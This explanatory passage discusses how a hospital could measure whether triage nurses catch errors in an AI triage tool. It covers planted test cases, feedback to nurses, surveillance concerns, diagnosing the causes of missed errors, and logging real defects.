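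No planted error should reach a patient. The software could show the correct urgency level as soon as the nurse has decided, or the hospital could run the audit on past cases. Immediate correction would also give nurses the feedback they normally lack. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they got feedback and were paid for accuracy. The vendor must keep the planted cases out of its retraining data, because otherwise the tool would learn from every planted error that a nurse accepted.

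The main drawback for staff is surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the monitoring data in performance reviews, and that a measure loses its value once people aim for a good score. Nurses who feared for their jobs might learn to recognise planted test cases and neglect real ones.

A poor result shows that nurses are catching fewer errors, but not why. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a rotation or retraining after missed errors, and each suits a different cause. To find the cause, the hospital could give the nurses similar cases without the tool and without a queue. If they judged these cases badly, they would need practice. Otherwise, they would need more time or a different way of working with the tool.

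Planted errors can test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each real defect, whether a person had reviewed the work, how severe the defect was and how long it took to discover. The hospital could adapt this proposal to track mistakes that nobody anticipated. It would then add a heart attack discovered on another ward to the triage record, next to the urgency level that the tool had suggested and the nurse had accepted.
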